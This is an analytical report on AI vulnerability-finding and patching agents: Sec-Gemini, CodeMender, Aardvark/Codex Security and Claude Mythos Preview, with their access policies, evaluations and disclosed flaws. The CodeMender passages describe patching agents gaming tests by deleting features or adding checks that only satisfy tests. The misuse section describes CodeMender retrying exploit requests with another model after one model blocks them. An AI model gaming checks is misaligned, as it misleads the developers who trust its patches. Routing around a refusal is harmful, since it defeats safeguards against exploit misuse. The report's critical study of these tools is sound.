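Sec-Gemini's clearest practical use was in Timesketch, Google's open-source program for investigating break-ins. After an attack, investigators collect records of logins, file changes, network connections and other events, and sort them by time. They may have hundreds of millions of records in hundreds of formats, and a difficult case can take weeks. In July 2025, Google announced that an agent based on Sec-Gemini would do the first part of this work automatically.

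Kantchelian, van Dantzig and Kramer (2025) presented the agent at the Black Hat security conference that summer, in a talk called *Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting*. Many older tools look for signatures, the known traces of particular attacks. The agent looked for signs of a break-in without a list of signatures and explained why the records it picked were suspicious. The developers also built a panel where investigators could inspect its findings, and improved the design using user feedback.

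Kantchelian and colleagues tested the agent on records from 100 real computer systems that attackers had broken into. This test was much closer to an analyst's job than CTI-MCQ. They write in their summary of the talk that the agent found most of the relevant records (high recall) and that most of the records it picked were relevant (high precision), but the summary does not include the numbers.

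Because the relevant records are so rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of an agent's findings wrong. Suppose a case has 100 million records, 200 of which belong to the attack. An agent that finds all 200 but also flags 0.001 percent of the others produces about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision is then about 200 out of 1,200, meaning only one in six of its findings is right. Investigators could check 1,200 records much faster than 100 million, but they could not trust the agent's account of the attack without checking it.

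Google added the log agent to Timesketch on November 14, 2025 (Google, 2025). Anyone can download Timesketch and read its code, but the download does not include the model. According to PyPI's *Sec-Gemini Python SDK*, programs that connect to Sec-Gemini need a valid access key, so Google could publish the software around the model and still decide who used the model.

### Still experimental in 2026

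Google kept working on Sec-Gemini in 2026. In January, Bursztein, by then at Google DeepMind, discussed it in the Google podcast episode *Why DeepMind Built a Security LLM Sec-Gemini* (2026). In February, Google (2026) fixed a bug that had stopped the Timesketch agent from reading events with a certain time format. The fix suggests that people were still using the feature, or at least testing it.

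Google does not appear to have announced a Sec-Gemini v2 or opened the assistant to everyone. PyPI's *Python SDK for Sec-Gemini* is version 3.2.0, but that number refers to the software for connecting to the model, not the model itself. Google also made PyPI's *Bring-Your-Own-Tool Client for Sec-Gemini*, an add-on that, judging by its name, lets users connect their own tools. SourcePulse's *sec-gemini by google*, a listing from about a year after Google created the public code repository, still calls the model experimental and shows no proposed code changes in the previous 30 days. This is a poor measure of how many people use the model, since testers don't need to contribute code, but there is little sign of a growing community around the model.

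Google built its next security models for a different purpose. In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Popa and Flynn (2026) address the problem of agents finding vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them, which an assistant for looking up known threats does little to solve.

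## CodeMender, October 2025 to July 2026: patches first, access later

Google announced CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that repairs vulnerabilities, on October 6, 2025, well before Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes how the agent works and gives its first results. At first, outsiders received CodeMender's patches but could not run the agent themselves. Google Cloud customers got access in July 2026.

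### Finding the cause of a crash

A crash report shows where a program failed, which may be far from the mistake that caused the failure. In one of Popa and Flynn's examples, the report showed a heap buffer overflow, in which a program accesses memory past the end of a block it reserved while running. The mistake was in how the program kept track of XML elements, the parts of a text document marked by opening and closing tags.

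XML elements can contain other elements, as in `<album><photo></photo></album>`. A program that reads XML usually keeps a stack, a list of the elements that are still open, adding an entry at each opening tag and removing the latest one at each closing tag. Popa and Flynn say only that the program managed its stack incorrectly, but a simplified example shows how this can lead to an overflow. Suppose the program fails to remove an entry when a closing tag contains an odd character. A document with thousands of such tags makes the stack grow until the program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it.

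Correcting the code that handles closing tags is a better patch than adding a length check at the line where the program crashed. The check would prevent this overflow, but the list would still show closed elements as open, and the program could misread the rest of the document or fail somewhere else.

CodeMender uses Google's Gemini Deep Think models, which reason for longer before answering. Like Naptime, it gives the model a debugger and a code browser. It adds tools for static analysis, which examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which observes a program as it runs. In the XML case, the agent used the debugger's output and a code search to trace the overflow back to the stack. The final patch changed only a few lines.

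Another patch dealt with an object's lifetime, the time between when a program creates the object and when it releases the object's memory. The project generated C code with a custom system, and CodeMender modified that system. The next run of the generator would probably have overwritten any direct edit to the generated code.

### Checking the patch

A patch can leave part of the flaw open or break something that used to work (a regression). The most basic test is to reopen the file that caused the crash and then run the project's own tests. CodeMender can also use fuzzing to try many variations of that file, in case the patch stops only the original. In differential testing, it gives the old and new versions of the program the same inputs and compares what they do. Both versions should treat ordinary XML documents identically, so any difference needs an explanation.

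CodeMender also has SMT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The conditions might describe what a few lines of code do and require that the program write outside its list. If the solver proves that no values satisfy them all, those lines cannot cause the overflow, provided the conditions describe the code correctly. Such a proof covers every input, rather than the single input a test covers, but it quickly becomes impractical as the code gets longer. Popa and Flynn do not say which of these checks CodeMender used on the XML patch.

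Next, a language model compares the original and modified code to look for regressions. Kotsovinos and Flynn liken such "critique" agents to peer reviewers and say the agents also check security and coding standards. If they find a problem, CodeMender revises the patch. In 2025, Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to an open-source project.

Each kind of check has gaps. *PatchBench* (2026), which introduces a test of patching agents, criticizes earlier evaluations for relying on a few inputs and the project's own tests. An agent could pass by deleting the feature that contains the flaw, since the malicious input would then do nothing and the project might have no test for the feature. A model that reads the patch might notice the deletion, but models also make mistakes. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), the verdicts of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on patches matched the results of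 running the patched programs in only 76 to 81 percent of cases, partly because the models sometimes rejected a good patch that looked different from the official one. CodeMender combines its critique model with other tools, so its error rate may be much lower, but Google still had good reason to have people check the patches.

### Bounds checks in libwebp

CodeMender can also change code in which nobody has found a flaw, to make future flaws harder to exploit. Google tried this on parts of libwebp, a widely used library for compressing images. The agent added annotations that tell the compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, how much memory each pointer may reach. Here is an invented example:

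```
void store(int *__counted_by(count) table, int count, int i, int value) {
    table[i] = value;
}
```

In ordinary C, `table` is just an address and carries no information about how many numbers fit there. The annotation `__counted_by(count)` supplies that number. With the `-fbounds-safety` option on, the compiler adds a check before the write, and the program stops if `i` is negative or too large instead of overwriting other memory.

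In 2023, attackers used a heap buffer overflow in libwebp, CVE-2023-4863, as part of a zero-click iPhone exploit, which required no action from the victim. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made this flaw unexploitable, along with most other buffer overflows in the annotated code.

This is plausible, because the checks stop the program at the point where an overflow would begin. A malicious image could still crash an app, and the checks don't protect code without annotations or prevent most other types of flaw. Google did not say that it had tried the 2023 exploit on the annotated library. Libwebp's developers had long since fixed that flaw, so the practical benefit is protection against overflows that nobody has found yet.

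Adding annotations is laborious because changing one pointer can cause errors wherever other code uses it. Popa and Flynn show CodeMender responding to a compiler error about a pointer named `bit_depths`, and correcting another error that its own changes had caused. In a third example, the agent rewrote a function, then corrected it after the model checking its work found that the new version behaved differently. Such checks matter because a wrong annotation could make the program stop when it opens a valid image.

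Researchers had given this work to language models before Google did. In *Enabling Memory Safety of C Programs using LLMs*, Mohammed, Lal and colleagues (2024) had models add similar annotations to programs of up to 20,000 lines and rewrite code where the annotations required it. In *CNnotator*, Byrnes (2026) tested models on a related type of annotation in small and medium-sized C programs. OpenAI's o3 got 90 percent right on the first attempt and 97 percent after further attempts. Byrnes notes that figuring out how a program uses memory is often tedious for people rather than difficult, which makes it a good job for a model whose output a compiler can check.

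### 72 accepted fixes

In the first six months of CodeMender's development, open-source projects accepted 72 of its security fixes into their official code. Some of these projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code, which shows that the agent could work on very large programs.

A maintainer's acceptance is better evidence than a benchmark score, because someone who knows the code has agreed to keep the change. But Google did not say how many patches it had submitted, so outsiders can't calculate an acceptance rate. Popa and Flynn write that projects had accepted "many" of the patches, which implies that others were pending or unsuccessful. They also do not say how many patches Google's own reviewers discarded, how many accepted patches later caused problems, or how many of the 72 were preventive changes rather than repairs of known flaws.

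Popa and Flynn promised technical papers "in the coming months", but Google does not appear to have published any about CodeMender. Their post quotes no maintainers. In May 2026, the analyst Chris Steffen said there was still no public data on the agent's false positives, its regressions or the accuracy of its fixes on companies' private code, according to CSO Online's *Google folds CodeMender into agent ecosystem amid push for AI-led AppSec* (2026). He expected Google to release some because large companies would ask for it before adopting the agent. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* still offered no formal evaluations by programming language.

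In *SoK*, a review of AI systems for vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) count CodeMender among the first agents to write patches for real software without human help, although people checked the patches. They place such agents at a level where most patches hold up but each one still needs checking. They also found that the evidence for agents' ability to check patches comes mostly from the agents' developers.

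OpenAI has published one of the figures that Google has not, the share of fixes that users later reversed. Lbath and colleagues report that it was 0.53 percent for Defense Factory, OpenAI's patching pipeline for partners. This rate can understate the number of faulty fixes, because users don't reverse a patch when they haven't noticed that it leaves part of a flaw open. Lbath and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 4,080 security fixes written by people, about 7 percent of which failed to remove the flaw completely.

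Tests of other agents give a rough idea of how hard it is to patch vulnerabilities automatically. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz* reports that the agent AutoCodeRover produced plausible patches for 61 to 72 percent of past flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. A plausible patch passes the available tests but may still be wrong.

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports much worse results from tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six severe and complicated flaws. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behavior. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code or added checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The researchers chose difficult flaws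 and sometimes gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, so these results do not predict CodeMender's success rate. But CodeMender's analysis tools and reviewers are supposed to catch this kind of failure, so Google's missing figures would be especially useful.

### Testers, then customers

In October 2025, Google planned to gradually contact interested maintainers of important open-source projects, offer them patches from CodeMender and use their feedback to improve the agent. It hoped to eventually release CodeMender to all software developers. Until then, maintainers could benefit from the agent without running it, and Google's staff were responsible for rejecting its bad patches.

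At its I/O conference in May 2026, Google invited select groups of experts to test CodeMender's API, which lets other programs use the agent, according to Field in *Google wants to compete with Anthropic's Mythos*. Google also announced plans to add CodeMender to its Agent Platform, where companies build and manage AI agents. Steffen told CSO Online that Google seemed to think large companies would not trust an automatic patching tool on its own and would want a system around it that controlled and recorded its actions.

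On July 21, 2026, Google opened a public preview of CodeMender to customers of the platform, who could run it with generally available models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) describes a broader product than the one Google introduced in October 2025. The new version scans a customer's code for flaws, tries to exploit them in a sandbox (an isolated environment the customer controls), and then writes patches. The exploit test removes some false positives and helps the customer decide which flaws to fix first.

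The agent runs on Google's computers, while a small program on the customer's machine compiles the code, runs the tests and tries the exploits. CodeMender shows each patch as a list of changed lines, and a developer must approve it before it becomes part of the company's code. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* promises customers never have to upload their entire codebase and Google will not use it to train models. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel also advertise "zero retention of source code data", but Google Cloud's documentation says Google may keep session data, including snippets of code, for up to seven days so customers can resume interrupted scans.

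Three companies praised CodeMender in Google's announcement. Scott Ponte, who runs security operations at the stockbroker Robinhood, made the most specific comment, saying that it had consistently found critical vulnerabilities that the company's other AI tools had missed completely. Staff at Salesforce and Palo Alto Networks praised the way it connects finding a flaw with fixing it. Google chose these comments, and none of the three companies said how many patches it had received or accepted. According to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*, Google planned to start charging after the preview for the text the models read and write, which would give customers a stronger reason to keep count.

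### Patches for OSS-Fuzz projects

Eight days after the preview opened, Google began attaching CodeMender's patches to reports from OSS-Fuzz. OSS-Fuzz had found tens of thousands of bugs in open-source projects since 2016, but maintainers still had to fix them. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), OSS-Fuzz now passes the details of a crash and the relevant source code to CodeMender, which explores several possible causes in parallel and writes a patch. Google then tests the patched program in an isolated environment to check whether it compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its other tests.

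Fuzzing is a good starting point for a patching agent. An agent that looks for flaws by reading code may report some that do not exist, and patching those wastes time. OSS-Fuzz reports come with a file that makes the program crash, so they are almost never false positives, and CodeMender can use the same file to test its patch. Kilian and Ingram add that most projects could not afford to scan all their code continuously with the best AI models.

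The new service covers only memory flaws in C and C++ programs. Projects that already use OSS-Fuzz receive patches by default but can opt out. Google had originally planned to approach interested maintainers, and the new default could have annoyed volunteers who were already receiving too much AI-generated code. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI patches take up more of maintainers' time than they save. Google therefore checks each project's rules and sends no patches if the project restricts AI-written code. During the beta, its engineers also review the patches before maintainers see them.

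This partly meets the demand FFmpeg's maintainers made in 2025 that Google send patches with its reports. But the announcement concerns OSS-Fuzz, and the reports in that dispute came from Big Sleep. Kilian and Ingram also describe the engineers' review as temporary. If Google ends it, maintainers will be the first people to look at the patches, and the service will save them time only if the patches are usually right.

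Lbath and colleagues found no evidence yet of faster patching in the public records they examined. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure program, the median time to a fix had stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. The OSS-Fuzz patches had been available for only three months when the researchers collected their data, and writing a patch is only part of the work of releasing a fix.

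### Reliability and misuse

Popa and Flynn said in 2025 that Google was taking "a cautious approach, focusing on reliability". Google's actions at the time fit this explanation. Its researchers reviewed every patch, and it planned to increase submissions gradually as it learned from maintainers' feedback. A bad patch can do harm even when nobody intends it. If libwebp's developers accept one, the mistake can spread to every program that uses the library.

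Misuse would have been a reasonable concern even then, because an agent that traces a crash to its cause is doing part of an attacker's work. But Google did not cite misuse as a reason for limiting access, and it hoped to offer the agent to every developer. Kotsovinos and Flynn did discuss criminals and state-backed attackers who use AI, but as a reason to build CodeMender. Cost may also have been a reason for limiting access, since running an agent with Deep Think models takes a lot of computing power, but Google did not mention this either.

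The way the restriction ended is weaker evidence for the reliability explanation. When Google opened the preview, it published no figures showing that the agent had become more reliable, and it left the final check to customers' own developers. Google may have had good internal results, or it may have decided that the agent was reliable enough for use under supervision. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April probably added some competitive pressure.

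By July 2026 Google was openly worried about misuse, but it restricted only a model and let any customer of the platform try the CodeMender agent with ordinary Gemini models, even though the agent could now build exploits. The version with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber went only to governments and trusted partners because the model was powerful and dual-use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (2026). Google Cloud promises that none of its engineers can read customers' data, so for ordinary customers it has to rely largely on safeguards in the models. By November, two of the newer public models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, could block requests to write an exploit or verify a vulnerability. When they did, CodeMender retried the request with a restricted security model if the customer had access to one, and otherwise with the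 ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash.

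## Aardvark, October 2025 to March 2026: OpenAI's private beta

OpenAI announced Aardvark, an agent based on GPT-5, in October 2025, the same month as CodeMender, and let a few outsiders use it from the start. Aardvark searched a team's source code for vulnerabilities, tried to confirm them and proposed patches. It had already run for several months on OpenAI's own code and that of some "alpha" partners. The private beta lasted until March 6, 2026, when OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security and opened it to paying customers.

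### From threat model to patch

Aardvark first reads a project's whole repository, including its files and their history, then writes a threat model, which describes what the project should protect and how an attacker might get in. According to *Codex Security*, OpenAI's help page for the renamed agent, the threat model covers attackers' entry points, sensitive data, important parts of the code and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts. The project's team can read and correct it.

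Suppose the project is a website for private photo albums. The threat model might record that anyone can open an account but only an album's owner may download it. Aardvark then checks each commit, a saved change to the code, against the threat model and the rest of the repository. One day a programmer makes this invented change, where a minus sign marks the old line and a plus sign the new one:

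```
  def download_album(user, album_id):
-     album = albums.find(album_id, owner=user)
+     album = albums.find(album_id)
      return album.as_zip()
```

The new code no longer checks who owns the album, so any user can download any album by guessing its number. An ordinary fuzzer would miss this because the code runs without crashing. Aardvark can identify it as a vulnerability because it conflicts with the threat model.

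The agent next tries to validate the flaw in a sandbox. It could start a copy of the site, create two accounts and use the second to try to download the first account's album. If the download succeeds, the flaw is real, and the team gets a description of the steps. In March 2026 OpenAI said the agent tests its findings this way "where possible", so some findings reach the team without a successful test. Validation works better if the customer provides an environment that resembles the real product.

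Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then writes a patch, and Aardvark scans it for new flaws. Aardvark does not change the code by itself. A developer can turn the patch into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before adding it to the code. OpenAI advises customers to have its automatic code reviewer check the patches for regressions.

When a team first connects a repository, Aardvark also searches its old commits, much as Big Sleep started from past code changes in SQLite. Unlike CodeMender, Aardvark does not rely on fuzzing or other traditional program analysis. OpenAI says Aardvark can find logic errors, incomplete fixes and privacy problems. These flaws often cause no crash that would confirm them, so Aardvark depends heavily on its validation step.

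### Joining the beta

OpenAI wanted to test Aardvark in "a variety of environments" and asked interested organizations to describe their teams and code. It planned to choose a small group that would have to use the agent during the beta and give feedback.

Testers also had to keep their code on GitHub Cloud, the github.com version of the code-hosting service, because Aardvark could not yet connect to anything else. This excluded companies that keep all their code on their own servers, as well as some open-source projects. The encryption library GnuTLS, in which OpenAI had already found flaws, might not have qualified because it handles its bug reports on GitLab, a rival service.

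Organizations received the beta agreement and data policy only after OpenAI had selected them, and they had to sign both. OpenAI promised on the sign-up form not to train its models on the testers' code. A model trained on a company's private code might later reproduce parts of it for someone else. OpenAI did not state on the form how long it would keep the code or the list of unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to an attacker, though the data policy may have covered this.

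OpenAI also planned to scan selected non-commercial open-source repositories for free. In December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) still described this as a plan and invited projects to apply. By March 2026, the company had begun admitting maintainers to a broader program, Codex for OSS, which gave them free ChatGPT accounts, code review and Codex Security.

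Maintainers with their own access can decide when to scan and can correct the threat model, instead of waiting for a stranger's report, but they still have to check the results. Maintainers told OpenAI that they already received too many poor reports, and the company said it would focus on findings it was confident about.

### Reports without a deadline

OpenAI also used the agent on open-source projects that had not asked for it, and privately reported the flaws it found. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed date for publishing them, whereas Project Zero has a 90-day limit. The company usually waits for the maintainer's consent before publishing.

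When OpenAI launched Aardvark, it said it had recently updated this policy, which it described as developer-friendly. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) had already left disclosure timelines "open-ended by default" in June. OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take maintainers longer to fix.

The policy has broad exceptions. OpenAI may publish without consent if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, if the maintainer does not respond or seems unlikely to act, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public. It may also inform government agencies. Maintainers have no deadline, but they can't be sure how long OpenAI will wait before publishing.

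OpenAI took a similar approach with GnuTLS. In two private reports, *Vulnerability in GnuTLS otherName SAN export* and *Vulnerability in GnuTLS SCT extension parsing*, it told the maintainers that it would not publish unless they agreed or OpenAI judged that the risk required publication. It also offered to help check a patch.

Under the policy, a security engineer at OpenAI reviews every automated finding before reporting it. The report normally gives the flaw's impact, the affected versions and, where possible, steps to reproduce it. The policy does not mention including a patch, although Aardvark writes patches for its users. FFmpeg's maintainers would probably have welcomed the lack of a deadline but wanted patches with the reports.

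Waiting also puts users at risk, because they can't turn off a vulnerable feature they don't know about. OpenAI has not published figures on how long developers take to fix the bugs it reports, so it is hard to say whether its policy works better than Google's deadlines.

### The 92 percent score

For its main accuracy test, OpenAI ran Aardvark on "golden" repositories that contained both known flaws and flaws OpenAI had planted. Aardvark found 92 percent of the flaws. This figure measures recall, which does not account for false positives.

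Suppose the repositories contained 50 flaws and Aardvark found 46 of them, a recall of 92 percent. If it also reported 4 flaws that did not exist, 92 percent of its reports would be correct. If it instead reported 460 that did not exist, its recall would be the same, but only about 9 percent of its reports would be correct, and a team would probably stop reading them.

Even as a measure of recall, the score is hard to interpret. OpenAI did not say how many flaws or repositories it used, or how other tools scored on the same test. A planted flaw may be easier to spot than one that experienced programmers have overlooked for years. GPT-5's training data may also have included descriptions of some of the known flaws.

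### 1.2 million commits

According to the March announcement, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits in testers' repositories over 30 days of the beta and reported 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones. That is roughly one critical finding for every 1,500 commits and one high-severity finding for every 114.

OpenAI presented the low rate of critical findings as a sign that the agent could identify serious problems without overwhelming reviewers with noise. A low rate means fewer reports to read, but all 792 critical findings could still be wrong. The rate also doesn't show how often programmers introduce serious flaws, because the agent scans a project's history when a team connects the project, and many of the commits may have been years old.

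Some of Aardvark's critical and high-severity findings may have been false or less serious than their ratings. When OpenAI launched Aardvark, it said that about 1.2 percent of commits introduce bugs. The critical and high-severity findings together amount to almost 0.95 percent of commits. If both figures applied to the same code, about four in five bugs would be serious vulnerabilities, which seems too many. However, the two samples may have been very different, and one commit can produce several findings.

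OpenAI reported that during the beta, the false positive rate fell by more than half across all repositories, and the rate of findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90 percent. It also said that in one case, noise fell by 84 percent over repeated scans of the same repositories.

These are relative reductions, and OpenAI did not give the rates before or after. The table halves three hypothetical starting rates. Its figures assume that the false positive rate is the share of findings that are false, and that the final rate applies to all 11,353 critical and high-severity findings.

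| False positives at the start | After falling by half | Real flaws among 11,353 findings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | about 6,200 |
| 40% | 20% | about 9,100 |
| 10% | 5% | about 10,800 |

A team could start fixing almost every finding immediately if 5 percent were false positives, but it would have to check each one first if 45 percent were.

The fall in exaggerated severity ratings is similarly hard to interpret. A real but minor flaw rated critical isn't a false positive, but it can still make a team drop more urgent work. If 40 percent of ratings were too high at first, a 90 percent fall would leave 4 percent, which would be very good. But the agent would also exaggerate less often if it rated everything lower, and it might then underrate some dangerous flaws. OpenAI did not say how often the agent underrated flaws.

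An agent can avoid many false positives by reporting only the flaws it is most confident about, but then it will miss more real ones. OpenAI did not publish a new recall score in March, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent still found 92 percent of the flaws on its test. OpenAI also did not say how many of the 11,353 findings the agent had reproduced in a sandbox, or how many the testers had fixed. Either number would have been a much better guide to how many were real.

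### Fourteen CVEs

Outsiders can check the flaws that OpenAI reported to open-source projects. The company counted 10 CVEs when it announced Aardvark and 14 in March, when it added that there had been "dual reporting on two". Its March list contains 16 CVE numbers: seven for Thorium, three for GnuTLS, and two each for GnuPG, the code-hosting program Gogs and the encryption library OpenSSL.

The ten CVEs at launch were probably those in GnuTLS and Thorium, whose maintainers had published them by mid-September 2025. If so, OpenAI added the four in Gogs and GnuPG during the beta, and the two in OpenSSL were the ones with dual reporting. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits those two to researchers at Aisle and Metadust and does not mention OpenAI, which may well have found them independently.

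In March OpenAI said it had reported "critical vulnerabilities" to projects including GnuTLS and Thorium, but the maintainers rated the flaws lower. Thorium is a malware analysis tool made by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA (2025) gave at least six of the seven Thorium flaws medium scores, between 4.2 and 5.4 out of 10. One let a stranger send unlimited verification emails to a new user. Another let someone with an old login token stay logged in after the password had changed. Flaws like these aren't critical, but they are worth fixing, and a fuzzer would have had trouble finding them.

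The GnuTLS maintainers rated one flaw medium and two low, according to *gnutls 3.8.10 fixes 4 CVEs* (Coopersmith, 2025). OpenAI's announcement exaggerated the risk more than its original reports, at least two of which had estimated a medium risk. The maintainers agreed with one of those two estimates and rated the other flaw low. They also noted that OSS-Fuzz had found the medium flaw, so fuzzing could find at least one of the vulnerabilities on OpenAI's list.

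The GnuPG case is much stronger evidence that OpenAI could find dangerous flaws. GnuPG encrypts and signs email and files. An encrypted message contains a session key, which unlocks the contents and is encrypted for the recipient. A malicious message could include an encrypted key that was too long, and GnuPG would write past the end of the memory reserved for the key, much like the photo viewer with its 64-byte caption.

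OpenAI reported the flaw on January 18, 2026. Its advisory, included in GnuPG's *gpg-agent stack buffer overflow in pkdecrypt using KEM* (2026), rated its severity high, while GnuPG's developers called the flaw critical. Nine days after OpenAI's report, Werner Koch announced the fix in *A critical GnuPG security update* (2026). He wrote that an attacker could easily use the flaw to crash the program and could very likely run code on the victim's computer.

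GnuPG's developers introduced the flaw when they changed an internal interface in version 2.5.13, released in October 2025. Commit scanning is meant to catch such mistakes before a release, but OpenAI found this one about three months after the release, and four days after it had reached the finished version of Gpg4win, GnuPG's Windows package. Without the report, the flaw might have reached many more users.

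It is not always clear how much of this work the agent did. In its disclosure policy, OpenAI promised to credit discoveries to "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark", but Koch and CISA named only OpenAI Security Research, which also employs human researchers. GnuTLS credited the discovery of one of its flaws to David Aitel, whom OpenAI lists among the contributors to Aardvark's launch post. OpenAI says the agent discovered the flaws on its March list, but the maintainers' notices don't show whether a person guided the search.

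Later credits are more specific. *Vulnerability Credits*, a count by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, includes 59 advisories that credit "OpenAI Codex Security (kylebot)". Several advisories can describe the same flaw, so there may be fewer separate vulnerabilities, but the count still suggests that the agent's public record grew considerably after the beta.

### NETGEAR and vLLM

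OpenAI named few of the testers, and detailed accounts by the testers are scarce. At launch, OpenAI said only that partners had praised the depth of the agent's analysis and that it found problems that occur only under complicated conditions.

In the March announcement, NETGEAR, which makes routers and other network equipment, said the results had "exceeded expectations". It said that the agent fitted easily into its development process, that the findings were clear and comprehensive, and that using the agent was like working alongside an experienced security researcher. Kovacs's *OpenAI Rolls Out Codex Security Vulnerability Scanner* also names NETGEAR as a tester but does not describe its results.

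A router maker is a demanding customer, because a flaw in its software can expose thousands of homes and offices. But OpenAI chose the quotation for its announcement and would not have included one from a less satisfied tester. NETGEAR also did not say how many findings it had received, how many were real or how many it had fixed.

The other named user was vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. OpenAI said the project had used Codex Security to find and patch problems as part of its normal work. Regular use suggests that the tool was worth the maintainers' time. But this is OpenAI's account, and it includes no quotation from the maintainers or list of the flaws they fixed.

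OpenAI reported that, in its own code, Aardvark found a server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a company's server send requests on the attacker's behalf. It also found a critical mistake in how a system kept customers' accounts separate. OpenAI's security team patched these and many other problems within hours. The company knows its own code and could ask the agent's developers for help, so other teams might need much longer.

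The maintainers who published OpenAI's findings did not review the agent either. Their notices show that they accepted the flaws as real and that GnuPG treated the report it received as urgent. The notices do not cover whether OpenAI also sent false reports, how good its explanations were, or how much work the reports took to check. The published CVEs leave out any report that a maintainer rejected.

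### Opening as Codex Security

On March 6, 2026, OpenAI began offering the renamed agent to ChatGPT Pro, Enterprise, Business and Edu customers as what it called a research preview, meaning the product was still unfinished. Use was free for the first month. Companies no longer had to apply for access, and individuals could use the agent through the Pro plan.

OpenAI said in October that it would broaden access as it learned from the beta, and the improvements it reported in March fit that plan. Testers also helped it improve how users describe their product to the agent. Users could now correct a finding's severity, and the agent would adjust the threat model for later scans. This suggests that OpenAI limited the beta mainly because the agent needed work.

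Competition may have influenced the release date. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic had launched a similar tool, Claude Code Security, a few weeks earlier, and Kovacs reports that shares of large security companies fell afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026) describes the release as part of growing competition with rival AI developers and traditional security firms.

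Fear of misuse explains the beta less well. In a December 2025 post, OpenAI was worried about misuse because its models' scores on capture-the-flag security puzzles had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. It was preparing for models that could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. But in the same post, OpenAI invited more applications for Aardvark and did not describe the agent as dangerous.

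OpenAI did not discuss misuse in the March announcement either, although the agent could write proof-of-concept exploits and an attacker could connect a copy of someone else's open-source project to it. OpenAI dealt with that risk mainly through the underlying models, and later offered vetted users versions with fewer refusals.

In July 2026 OpenAI published the code of a command-line version of Codex Security, which developers can also build into their automatic tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*, points out that the scanner behind it was still in limited beta for approved customers. Anyone could read and modify the program, but they needed OpenAI's approval to run scans with it. Google similarly released the Timesketch log agent without the Sec-Gemini model.

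OpenAI's *Get started with the Codex Security plugin* describes another way to use it, by installing a plugin in Codex and choosing a folder of code to scan. This removes the requirement to host the code on GitHub, which had kept some organizations out of the beta.

On September 30, OpenAI added continuous review of GitHub commits to the online version, now called Codex Security Cloud, according to *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits* (Daws, 2026). Aardvark's testers had used a similar feature a year earlier.

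On its help page, OpenAI still calls the product a research preview for the same four groups of customers. OpenAI now charges by the token, the small unit of text a model reads or writes, and existing customers must agree before paid use begins. Scanning stops if the money runs out. OpenAI recommends starting with a few repositories and a dedicated group of reviewers, because setting up the agent and sharing its findings still involve a fair amount of manual work.

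## Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026: access limited for fear of misuse

On April 7, 2026, a month after OpenAI opened Codex Security to paying customers, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. Anthropic feared that people would misuse the model's hacking ability, so it released the model only for security work, to organizations that would use it to find and fix flaws. Google and OpenAI had limited access to their earlier agents mainly because the agents still needed work.

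According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg was on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic worried most about complete attacks, such as one in which the model combined several Linux flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the computer.

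### Partners and terms

Project Glasswing had eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement.

Partners had to use the model for defensive work, on their own software or on open-source projects. Anthropic expected this to include penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Partners could therefore use many of the same methods as criminals, as long as the purpose was defensive.

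Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source groups: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

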